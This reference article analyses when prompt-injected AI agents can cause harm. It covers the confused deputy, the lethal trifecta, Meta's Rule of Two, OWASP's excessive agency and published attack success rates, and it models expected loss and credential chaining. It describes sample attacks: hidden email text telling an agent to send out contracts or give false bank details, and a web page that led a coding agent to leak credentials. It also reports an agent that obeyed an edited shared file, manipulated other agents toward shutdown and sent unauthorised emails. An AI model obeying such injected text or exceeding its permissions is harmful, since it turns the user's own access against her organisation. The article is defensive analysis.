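# When a prompt-injected AI agent can cause harm: data access, unconfirmed operations and self-directed reconnaissance

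## Agents, prompt injection and borrowed authority

An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as searching files, sending email or running code. Companies use agents to sort mail, query databases and process orders, and much of what these agents read comes from outside the company. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Because the agent holds permissions on its user's behalf, a successful injection lets the attacker use those permissions. The resulting harm depends much less on the wording of the attack than on what the agent can read, what it can do without anyone's approval, and what it can find out about systems that the attacker has never seen.

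### One request, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent of it, developers put a program around it that runs a loop. The program gives the model a context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The model then writes either an answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and starts again. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents to resist injection, write the context at step $t$ as

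$$H_t = (s,\ t_u,\ a_{1:t-1},\ o_{1:t-1})$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the agent; $t_u$ is the user's task; the $a$ terms are the agent's actions so far; and the $o$ terms are observations, everything the tools have returned. The system prompt and the task come from people the agent ought to obey, but the observations can come from anyone.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her agent to summarise the latest email from a supplier. The context initially holds the system prompt and her request. The model calls the mail tool, which adds the full text of the email to the context. The email contains a price list, some delivery dates and a paragraph in a colour that doesn't show on her screen. This paragraph tells any AI assistant to find the company's contracts with rival suppliers and send them to an outside address. The model generates its next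 action from everything in the context. Usually it writes the summary. If it calls the file search tool to look for contracts, it has begun to treat part of the email as an instruction. It is then an injected agent, which means it is following an attacker's instructions while holding its normal permissions.

The manager may not notice the attack, because the agent can do the attacker's task and still complete hers. He et al. ran one persistent attack against an undefended open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 40 tasks. The agent completed the attacker's task in 28 cases and the user's in 39, so it completed both in at least 27.

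A paragraph in an email can influence an agent's actions because a language model has no separate channels for commands and data. A programmer can pass a database a command and a customer's name separately, so that the name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains. In *SoK*, a classification of injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) trace the weakness to the design choice that makes these models useful, which is that any sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) in the context window can in principle influence the next action. Vendors mark where each piece of text came from and train models to give some sources more authority than others. The system prompt ranks near the top, the user's message ranks lower, and tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and attackers write text to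 defeat it, for instance by imitating the format of a higher-ranked channel or by claiming that the user's task is already complete.

Even with better labelling, whether a sentence is data or an instruction would still depend partly on what the user wanted. If the manager asks her agent to "deal with" the supplier's email, then a request in it for a signed delivery note is part of the job. He et al. train their agents on the reasonable rule that an observation may supply data for a goal the user authorised but cannot authorise a new one. To apply this rule, the model still has to judge how far the user's goal extends, with the attacker's text in its context.

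The email is a case of indirect injection, where the attacker's text sits in content that the agent reads for someone else. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the operator's. This is close to a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to produce what its safety training forbids, and in both cases the model can refuse. Refusal is a poor response to indirect injection because the manager still needs her summary. In tests by He and colleagues, PromptGuard, a filter that discards any content it flags, let through only 0.24% of injections under one attack, but the agent behind it finished the user's task just 16.19% of the time. Recent models also handle direct injection better than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on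 direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones, in OpenAI's own tests. Indirect injection is also the larger worry for an organisation because the attacker doesn't need an account, only an email address to write to.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described this situation decades before language models. It tells of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run. Customers who ran this one could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a separate file, so the engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in its home directory, where Tymshare also kept its billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that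 file, but the compiler was, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

Hardy found each of the obvious fixes inadequate. A check for the directory's name would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a check for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody added the extra permission. He concluded that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, the customer and itself, and had no way to specify which authority a given write should use. A confused deputy, as the term is still used, is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them.

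The injected agent fits this pattern. The attacker who wrote the hidden paragraph cannot open the company's contracts folder, but the agent can, because the manager or her IT department gave it access. When the agent searches the folder, the file server receives a valid request from an authorised account and has no basis for refusing it. The attacker gains no new permissions and uses only those the company had already granted for other purposes.

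The agent is a worse deputy than the compiler in two respects. Hardy's customer could supply only a file name, whereas an email supplies free text, which can describe any sequence of steps that the agent's tools allow. The customer also had an account at Tymshare, while an email can come from anyone. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The compiler would have written debugging output only with a capability that the customer handed over, and the customer had none for the billing file. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes the same remedy for AI agents, but it does not carry over directly. Hardy's compiler already distinguished debugging text from statistics and only lacked a way to express which permission applied to each. An agent that has read a hostile email may be unable to tell whose request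 it is following when it opens the contracts folder, so something other than the model has to match permissions to tasks.

An injected agent differs from other threats that can leave similar traces in a log, such as a malicious employee. The employee has a motive, knows the organisation and can wait months for a good moment. The agent has no motive of its own, and the attacker behind it is outside the company and often knows little about its systems. Disciplinary rules, background checks and the fear of prosecution, which help guard against malicious employees, have no effect on the agent.

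An attacker with a stolen password can log in, look around, and decide what to do next based on what they find. An attacker using prompt injection typically has to write the instructions in advance and sees only what the agent sends back, if anything. But the usual responses to a stolen password, changing it or requiring a second login factor, don't help when the requests come from the right account on the right machine.

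The last related problem is an agent that does damage with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, describes tests in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions can lead an agent into mistakes. Even with a written policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, in 8.0% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.0%. A leaked file does the same damage whether or not an attacker caused the leak, and limiting what an agent can read and do helps in both cases. Training a model to ignore outside instructions does not help when the agent has misread its own user.

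### Why assume that some injections succeed

Few people working on prompt injection expect developers to be able to train agents to ignore every injection, though doing so would remove the rest of the problem. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable", and name OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those who have said so publicly. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, takes the same position on Google's office software. The measurements are better evidence than these statements, which come from interested parties, and a vendor has reasons to lower expectations.

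*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. According to the summary of its results in *AutoPI* (2026), a later study of automated attacks, attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks measures only its resistance to those attacks, and a real attacker can try others.

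He and colleagues found that a model trained on more prompt injections can be easier to hijack with new ones. They had two existing attack tools collect successful injections against a small model, then retrained the model on each collection. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection (7,132 injections) in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on the smaller one (4,282). The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons they ran. They think this probably happened because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Their method, PIPETTE, therefore rewards its attacking model for successful injections that use a technique not yet in the collection. It also trains the agent to check each planned step against the user's task.

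Two small models trained this way gave in to fewer than 0.5% of standard attacks on average, compared with 33% and 13% without protection. The harder test used 40 tasks and an attacker that could rewrite its text about 250 times per task, learning from each failure. The attacker succeeded on 0% to 10% of the tasks across three models. As Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out, the team chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, so 10% overstates the risk on an average task. But the attacker ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions tailored to the defence, which would tend to understate the risk. With only 40 tasks, each one moves the result by 2.5 percentage points.

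The large commercial models have improved quickly too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in its internal tests, up from 96.23%. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives lower success rates for attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. These numbers can't reliably rank the two companies, because Anthropic's card puts Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts and OpenAI's puts it at 27.0%, so the two tests cannot have been identical.

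Even for a single model, the attack success rate depends heavily on the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03% for the same model in a coding environment against an adaptive attacker, which Anthropic's added safeguards reduced to 2.09%. The most encouraging result, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those trials were independent, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 2.3%. Future attackers also won't draw from the same scenarios.

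Small rates matter because attackers can repeat themselves. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and the table below shows how far the published figures differ from this formula, which the last column applies to the single-attempt rate. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for an agent operating a graphical desktop without added safeguards.

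| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured value is lower than the formula predicts, probably because a single rate averages over unlike scenarios. In the extreme case where an attack always succeeds in one scenario in a hundred and never in the others, the average success rate stays at 1% however often the attacker repeats the attempt. The formula therefore overstates what blind repetition achieves. But it also doesn't account for attackers learning from failures, or sending the same text to a thousand companies at once to find the one whose setup is weak.

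The formula depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate, but nobody has published a count of how many injections a typical company's agents encounter. If an agent encountered one competent injection a day, a 0.2% success rate would give roughly even odds of a hijacking within a year.

In April 2026, Google published a scan of the public web for prompt injections. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each passage was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. Much of what remained was mild, including jokes that change an assistant's tone, notes to guide AI summaries, attempts to have assistants recommend a business, and pleas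 or traps to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some to make an agent delete the files on its user's machine. The researchers judged these malicious injections crude and mostly the work of individuals experimenting, and found little sign of the advanced techniques that security researchers had already published.

Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no base count, so the figure shows the direction of change but little about scale. Damianakis and Psounis cite another scan that found over 12,000 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, about one in 100,000. Both scans probably undercount, since a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar ones, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. Neither scan would catch the supplier's email. An attacker targeting a particular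 company can send the text straight to the inbox that the agent reads, so he has no reason to post it on a public page.

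## What has to be true before an injected agent can do harm

An attacker gains nothing just by getting the purchasing manager's agent to obey a hidden paragraph. The agent must also be able to reach something worth stealing or damaging, and be able to act on it. Three published lists describe when an agent can do this: Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, Meta's Agents Rule of Two, and the entry on excessive agency in OWASP's ranking of AI security risks. The lists cover different harms, so an agent that passes one can fail another.

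### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication that could carry data out. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control and get into the model's input. His claim, which is limited to data theft, is that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three capabilities into finding private data and sending it to the attacker.

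An agent can communicate externally through any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. Willison's example is a connector that gave agents access to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Through it alone, an agent could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and propose code changes in a way that exposed the private code.

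Willison argues in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* (2025) that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the three capabilities, and that the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to remove. Researchers had found the flaw in a dozen or more commercial products, and the vendors had usually removed that channel. But no vendor can do this for a user who combines tools from several vendors, because each controls only its own tools.

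### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and extends it beyond theft. It describes an agent by three properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something stored outside the conversation, such as a record, a file or a setting. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session (one continuous run with a shared context). An agent that needs all three should not run on its own; a person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them. Meta applies this rule to four hypothetical agents.

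| Agent | Properties kept | Restriction on the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Email-Bot, which manages an inbox | Any two | It reads mail only from trusted senders, or has no sensitive data, or writes only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft |
| Travel assistant for the public | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
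| Web research assistant | A and C | Its browser runs in isolation without the user's logins, and it gets little private information beyond the request |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits data according to who wrote it, and people review what the filter wrongly blocks |

Most of these restrictions narrow a property without removing it. The travel assistant still makes bookings and payments, but a person confirms each one. Because a property counts as absent once a developer has restricted it, "no more than two" is a looser limit than it sounds, and the protection depends on how well the restriction works.

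Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session, provided the change goes one way. An agent might browse the web with no access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to those systems. Any injection it picked up on the web is still in its context, so an attacker may already control the agent when it opens the internal files, but the agent can't send them out. Meta's short description mentions only disabling communication. Since property C also includes changing state, the agent would have to lose the ability to change internal records too, or the injection could make it damage them. If the agent later regained web access in the same session, its context would hold both the injection and the private data.

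Meta claims that following the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It calls the reduction in severity deterministic, meaning that it comes from how developers build the system, not from the model behaving well. Meta does not claim that the rule covers the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, spam, or lesser outcomes such as misinformation in the agent's answer. A design that follows the rule can also fail, for instance when a user clicks through a warning without reading it. In a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces, someone who helped write the rule called it a minimum bar and not a sufficient level of security.

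### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, starts from the damage instead of the attacker. In OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the term means the weakness that lets an AI system take damaging actions after unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from its model, whatever caused that output. An injection is one possible cause and a hallucination is another. OWASP traces the weakness to one or more of these:

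- Excessive functionality: the agent has tools or functions that its job doesn't require. A developer who wants an agent to read documents installs a tool that can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the tool's account has more power in other systems than the job requires. A tool for reading one user's files logs in with an account that can open everybody's.
- Excessive autonomy: high-impact actions go ahead with no independent check. A tool deletes a user's documents without asking her.

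OWASP illustrates all three causes with an assistant that only needs to read incoming mail to summarise it, but whose mail tool can also send. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers one fix per cause: a tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a requirement that the user review and send each message by hand. These fixes restrict sending but not what the agent can read, so an injected assistant could still search the whole inbox and use what it finds to mislead its user.

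Whether tools and permissions are "excessive" also depends on the agent's job. If the purchasing agent has to read contracts, negotiate by email and place orders, it may have no unnecessary tools or permissions, but an injection could still do great damage through it. Autonomy is then the only item on OWASP's list left to reduce.

OWASP's 2026 edition moved excessive agency from sixth place to third and kept the same three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking was tested against thousands of real incidents, according to OWASP's announcement (2026). In the announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security firm that supports the project, says that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Prompt injection is still first, but it would not make the top ten on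 incident counts alone. OWASP thinks its count is low because security teams work hard to stop it. The count could also be low because attackers seldom try, or because victims don't recognise an injection as the cause, so the ranking is weak evidence of how often injections do harm.

### Why removing one condition can be enough

The advice to remove a condition depends on an argument that the lists mostly leave implicit:

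1. Harm needs a path from the attacker's text to a harmful effect.
2. The agent must be able to take every step on that path with the tools and permissions it has.
3. Nothing may stop it along the way. No person refuses, no filter blocks the message, and nobody reverses the action in time.
4. So removing any one step closes that path.

Course slides from UT Austin describe the first premise in terms of a source and a sink, a framing they credit to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The source is something an outsider can influence, such as an email or a web page, and the sink is a tool that can change or disclose something. The second premise depends on what the systems allow, whatever the owner intended, which is why a confused deputy can do harm.

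The conclusion holds for one path at a time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the logic for a different threat, in which an attacker has compromised agents in advance, but it applies here too. A path works only if all its conditions hold, but one working path is enough to cause harm. A defender therefore wants a cut set, which is a set of conditions whose removal breaks every path. In the paper's model, one reliable authorisation check outside the agent does this. Protected offline backups can't undo the first deletion, but they keep it from becoming a lasting or widespread loss.

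In these terms, Willison's claim is that every path to data theft runs through the same three capabilities, so that removing any one of them is a cut set for theft. Other harms have other paths. A rough formula for three kinds of harm (theft, damage and misinformation) is

$$\text{harm is possible} \iff U \wedge \big[(P \wedge E) \vee W \vee R\big]$$

where $U$ means that an attacker's text can reach the agent, $P$ that the agent can read private data, $E$ that it can send data outside, $W$ that it can change something that matters, and $R$ that somebody relies on its answers. Only $U$ is on every path. Unfortunately it is also the hardest to remove from an agent whose job is to read other people's mail.

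### Damage without private data

Suppose a warehouse agent reads delivery notes from outside carriers and updates the stock records. The records aren't confidential, and the agent can't send anything to anyone. An injection that makes the agent delete the records could still halt shipping for days. The trifecta doesn't cover this case, because the agent lacks two of the three capabilities. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) widens the third condition to include modifying databases and writing to persistent memory, but still requires privileged access to data.

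Willison himself wrote in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft and that there are "even nastier risks". He welcomed Meta's rule because it added changing state. Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe", and in an update to the post he objected to that label for one pair, untrusted input and the power to change things. He argued that this pair can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data, and that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

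Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B may write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter for its user's security, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label "safe" to "lower risk".

On Ayzenberg's reading, the warehouse agent has all three properties and needs supervision, which is the right result. But this reading makes a system's sensitivity depend on how much harm a change to it would do, so a developer has to work out the possible damage before applying the rule that was meant to identify it. A developer who takes B to mean confidential data will decide that the warehouse agent has only A and C, and let it run unsupervised.

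Ayzenberg's reply also concerns outcomes for the agent's own user, but an injected agent could harm other people. Meta's web research assistant can fill in forms on any site, so an injection could make it post spam or flood a stranger's site with requests, and its user might lose nothing.

### Internal documents that outsiders can edit

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent called Ash worked from a shared file, its "constitution", which carried information and instructions from one session to the next. Someone other than Ash's owner could edit the file, and added holidays on which agents were supposed to behave in unusual ways. Ash complied. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, removed users from a chat server, sent unauthorised emails, and shared the altered constitution with other agents. Removing the users didn't require any private data.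 A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an attacker may not need to send the agent anything if they can edit something it already consults.

Whether a document is trusted therefore has to depend on who can write to it, wherever the company stores it. In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter asked whether the data in a company's customer database counts as trusted. Willison answered that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted, including a database that takes entries from a web form. The commenter pointed out that storing a single email would then make the whole database untrusted. That is inconvenient but seems correct, because much of what a company records about its customers and suppliers is text they wrote.

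Meta's coding agent filters content by author. The filter fails if a trusted employee pastes an outsider's text into an internal page, or if an attacker takes over a trusted account. An Email-Bot that reads only messages from close friends has the same weakness, because a friend can forward an outsider's text.

Prompt injection requires untrusted text, more or less by definition, but an agent can cause harm without it, as OpenAI's workplace tests with no attacker showed. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) adds that a cooperative agent can go beyond its assignment simply because its credential allows it, or carry a sensitive value from one tool into another.

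### An agent that only gives wrong answers

An injected agent can cause harm even with very little access. Suppose the purchasing agent can read the supplier's email and answer the manager's questions, but has no other tools or data. The hidden paragraph can still get it to report that the supplier has changed its bank account. The manager then uses her own authority to pay the next invoice to the attacker, and the agent's log shows only that it read and summarised an email.

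Willison quotes a milder example from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, in which attackers try to bias an agent's opinion while it shops. Meta excludes misinformation from its rule because it considers the consequences less serious. OWASP ranks misinformation separately from excessive agency, and in 2026 it moved misinformation from ninth place to seventh. Its definition covers misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or another agent.

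Meta is often right that the consequences are less serious, because a person can notice the error. But a false account number on a large invoice can cost a company more than a leaked price list. An attacker's text and someone who believes the agent are therefore enough to cause harm, even if the agent has no private data and no tool that acts on the world. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, so the company has to rely on checks that don't go through the agent, such as calling the supplier before changing payment details.

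### Why the conditions are not sufficient

An agent can have all three of Willison's capabilities for years without losing anything. For harm to occur, an attacker has to get text in front of the agent and the model has to follow it, though recent models resist most single attempts. The agent then has to find something valuable and send it out before anyone intervenes. Agents that meet every condition on the lists are all exposed to harm, but they can differ enormously in how much harm is likely.

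The conditions also come in degrees. Anthropic designed the tool that its Claude assistant uses to fetch web pages so that attackers could not use it to steal data. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a hole that Ayush Paul found in this design, which had impressed Willison. Users who thought they had only two of the trifecta's three capabilities in fact had all three. A yes-or-no checklist can't show how likely such a hole is or how much it would matter.

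### A simple account of expected loss

The following formula is this reference's own simplification and comes from none of the published lists. For each injection that reaches an agent,

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i o_i \, f_i \, u_i \, L_i$$

The sum runs over the paths to harm. For path $i$, $o_i$ is the chance that the agent obeys the injection, $f_i$ is the chance that it then finds the path, $u_i$ is the chance that nothing stops it once it has found the path, and $L_i$ is the loss if it completes the path. If two paths lead to the same loss, such as two ways of leaking one file, the sum should count that loss only once.

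Each chance is conditional on the one before. OpenAI reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with a plausible story. A story good enough to fool the model may also fool the person who approves its requests. If that person approves 5% of the requests produced by crude injections but 50% of those produced by well-written ones, $u_i$ is closer to 50% than to 5%, because most of the crude injections have already failed to fool the model.

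Suppose the hidden paragraph asks the purchasing agent to send out the company's contracts, delete its open orders and give the manager false bank details. In this invented example, the agent obeys 1% of the time. If it tries to send the contracts, there is a 55% chance that it finds the files and an 80% chance that nothing stops it, and the loss would be \$500,000. The agent can already see the orders and the email, so it is certain to find what it needs for the other two actions. Each would cost \$20,000, and the chance that nothing stops the agent is 50% for deleting the orders and 20% for giving false bank details. The table shows the expected loss in dollars per injection, first with these figures and then with one change at a time.

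| Change | Contracts | Orders | Bank details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 100 | 40 | 2,340 |
| Agent can read only the sender's own contract, worth \$20,000 | 88 | 100 | 40 | 228 |
| A person must confirm outgoing email and misses 10% of thefts | 275 | 100 | 40 | 415 |
| Agent cannot search for files | 400 | 100 | 40 | 540 |
| Agent cannot search, but the attacker knows where the contracts are | 4,000 | 100 | 40 | 4,140 |
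| Agent cannot send anything outside | 0 | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The agent's reach, meaning everything it can read with its tools and credentials, determines the size of the loss. Confirmation determines the chance that something stops the agent. Self-directed reconnaissance, in which the injected agent searches for things the attacker didn't know about, determines the chance of finding a path. These factors overlap, since a wider reach also adds new paths and a longer search may turn up more valuable files. But separating them explains why no single measure helps with everything. None of these changes, for example, affects the false bank details.

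Probabilities can give false comfort in security, as Willison has argued in response to an article in *The Economist*. The article compared developers of AI systems with Victorian engineers, who couldn't be sure of their materials and so built in tolerances and redundancy. Willison says he mostly agreed, but not when it comes to security, where he considers 99% a failing grade because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. The same objection applies to the table, because an attacker who studies a defence can raise the chances listed there.

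An attacker can't raise a chance that is exactly zero, which is a reason to remove a capability rather than just make its misuse unlikely. But the chance is rarely exactly zero, as the hole in Claude's tool shows. Limiting the possible loss still works after every other safeguard has failed. For coding agents, Willison (2025) recommends that any credentials they can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.

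Reconnaissance differs from the other conditions because an attacker can do without it. Let $k$ be the chance that the attacker already knows where to send the agent, and $r$ the chance that the agent finds the way by searching. If the two are independent, then

$$f = 1-(1-k)(1-r)$$

The table uses assumed values of 10% for $k$ and 50% for $r$, which give the 55% in the first row. If the agent can't search, $r$ is zero and $f$ falls to 10%. But if the attacker knows the location, $k$ and $f$ are both 100%, whether or not the agent can search. Hardy's customer at Tymshare, who knew the name of the billing file, was in that position.

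Willison (2025) describes the other extreme, a demonstrated attack on Google's AI coding tool Antigravity that doesn't require the attacker to know what the user's workspace contains. PromptArmor, a security firm, planted instructions in a web page that posed as a technical guide. The agent collected credentials and code from the workspace and sent them out through a browser. Removing an agent's ability to search therefore helps most against strangers and does very little to stop a former employee who remembers where contracts are stored.

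## How much valuable data the agent can reach

In the invented example above, limiting the purchasing agent to one supplier's contract cut the expected loss by about 90%, although the agent was just as likely to obey injected instructions. The limit narrowed the agent's reach, which includes everything it can read, whether or not its task needs it. Companies seldom choose an agent's reach deliberately, and more often copy permissions set up years earlier for a different purpose.

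### Reach, need and permission

When the purchasing manager asks the agent to summarize one email, "what the agent can see" could mean several very different sets of documents. The sizes here are invented.

| Set of documents | Size |
|---|---|
| What the task needs | 1 |
| What the manager knows she may open | 3,000 |
| What her account can open | 40,000 |
| What a company-wide agent account can open | 900,000 |

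If the agent logs in as the manager and its tools can open every file type, it can reach 40,000 documents, though she would probably guess 3,000. An injected agent can use all 40,000 because its permissions don't change with the task.

An agent can reach more data than its task requires even when it has no unnecessary tools. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, a method for measuring surplus access, describe a banking agent whose user asks it to read a landlord's notice and adjust her rent payment. The agent needs a tool that reads files, but the same tool can also open a file about a change of address, which has nothing to do with the rent. If a tool accepts any file name, an agent with only that tool can reach a great deal of data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several levels at which a company can limit access, including which tools the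 agent has, which objects it may name when it calls them, and how much of the result the model receives.

### How reach outgrows what anyone intended

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as the employee it works for. It then inherits every permission the employee has collected, which can include folders for projects that ended years ago and sites that colleagues shared with the whole company to avoid listing names. Companies grant access by role because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out, nobody could set a person's permissions separately for each task. Permissions also accumulate because removing them can interrupt someone's work, while leaving them in place causes no visible problem.

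Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* argues that this surplus did little harm while people held it, because people use judgement, fear for their jobs and work slowly. That is partly right, but an attacker with a stolen password could always use it too. With an agent, an outsider may be able to use it just by emailing the employee.

Other companies give the agent a single account that it uses for everyone. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers across a company and runs under company-wide credentials. A developer who isn't allowed to open some piece of source code can get it by asking the agent. With a shared account like this, it hardly matters whose agent session an attacker hijacks, because an injection sent to a trainee has the same reach as one sent to a director.

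A separate account for the agent could have fewer permissions than any employee, but it becomes a problem when it accumulates the permissions every department needs. If purchasing, payroll and the legal team share one agent account, the agent can open salary files while checking a delivery date. Goel suggests replacing the shared account with tokens that carry only the permissions of the user making the request. This removes the problem, but the agent still gets any permissions the employee has but doesn't need.

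According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, surfaces only data that the user has permission to view. But some files have been protected only because nobody knew where to look. Suppose someone in human resources once saved a salary spreadsheet on a site open to all staff. The purchasing manager has permission to open it but never has, because she doesn't know it exists. If she asks Copilot about pay, it may find the spreadsheet and quote from it.

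*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) cites a November 2024 news report whose headline said Copilot customers had discovered that it could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails. Orchestry's *Microsoft 365 Copilot data access controls* explains that people searching a document library find only what they look for, while Copilot retrieves broadly and brings up content they didn't explicitly request. Orchestry, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, also reports from its own data that only 13% of administrators could correctly describe how one common default for sharing links works, so many may not know how widely their files are open.

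An agent's reach can be smaller than its user's permissions, because an administrator can hide a site from Copilot and still let employees open it. That reach can also grow without any change in permissions. Microsoft notified customers that Copilot would start drawing on private communities and private events. The permission rule stayed the same, but the feature was on by default and customers could not turn it off. A company that had listed what Copilot could read would have had to update its list.

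### Records, credentials and what an attacker wants

The value of data to an attacker depends on its sensitivity, its volume, and whether it gives access to anything else. Sensitivity depends on who gets the data. A list of negotiated prices is worth a lot to a rival supplier but almost nothing to a criminal who sells identities. The company's loss can also be much larger than the attacker's gain, for instance when a leak of customer records brings legal claims. Volume matters most when each item is worth little on its own, as with customers' addresses. Some routes for getting data out carry only a few hundred characters at a time, so an attacker who has to use one would prefer a password to a long list of addresses.

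An attacker who steals a credential, such as a password, access key or login token, can use it to get into other systems, so the possible loss keeps growing until the company cancels the credential. If the attacker steals a record such as a contract, the loss is limited to the information in it, but the company can't make that information secret again.

Suppose the purchasing agent's account opens four systems: email, a shared drive, a supplier database and the ordering system. A setup note on the drive, left from an old reporting project, contains a key that still works. The key opens the accounts ledger, payroll, the customer database and the warehouse system. After reading that one file, the injected agent can reach eight systems instead of four.

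The general rule is easy to write down. Let $R_0$ be the systems that the agent's account opens, and let $K(R)$ be the systems that credentials stored anywhere in $R$ would open. Then

$$R_{n+1} = R_n \cup K(R_n)$$

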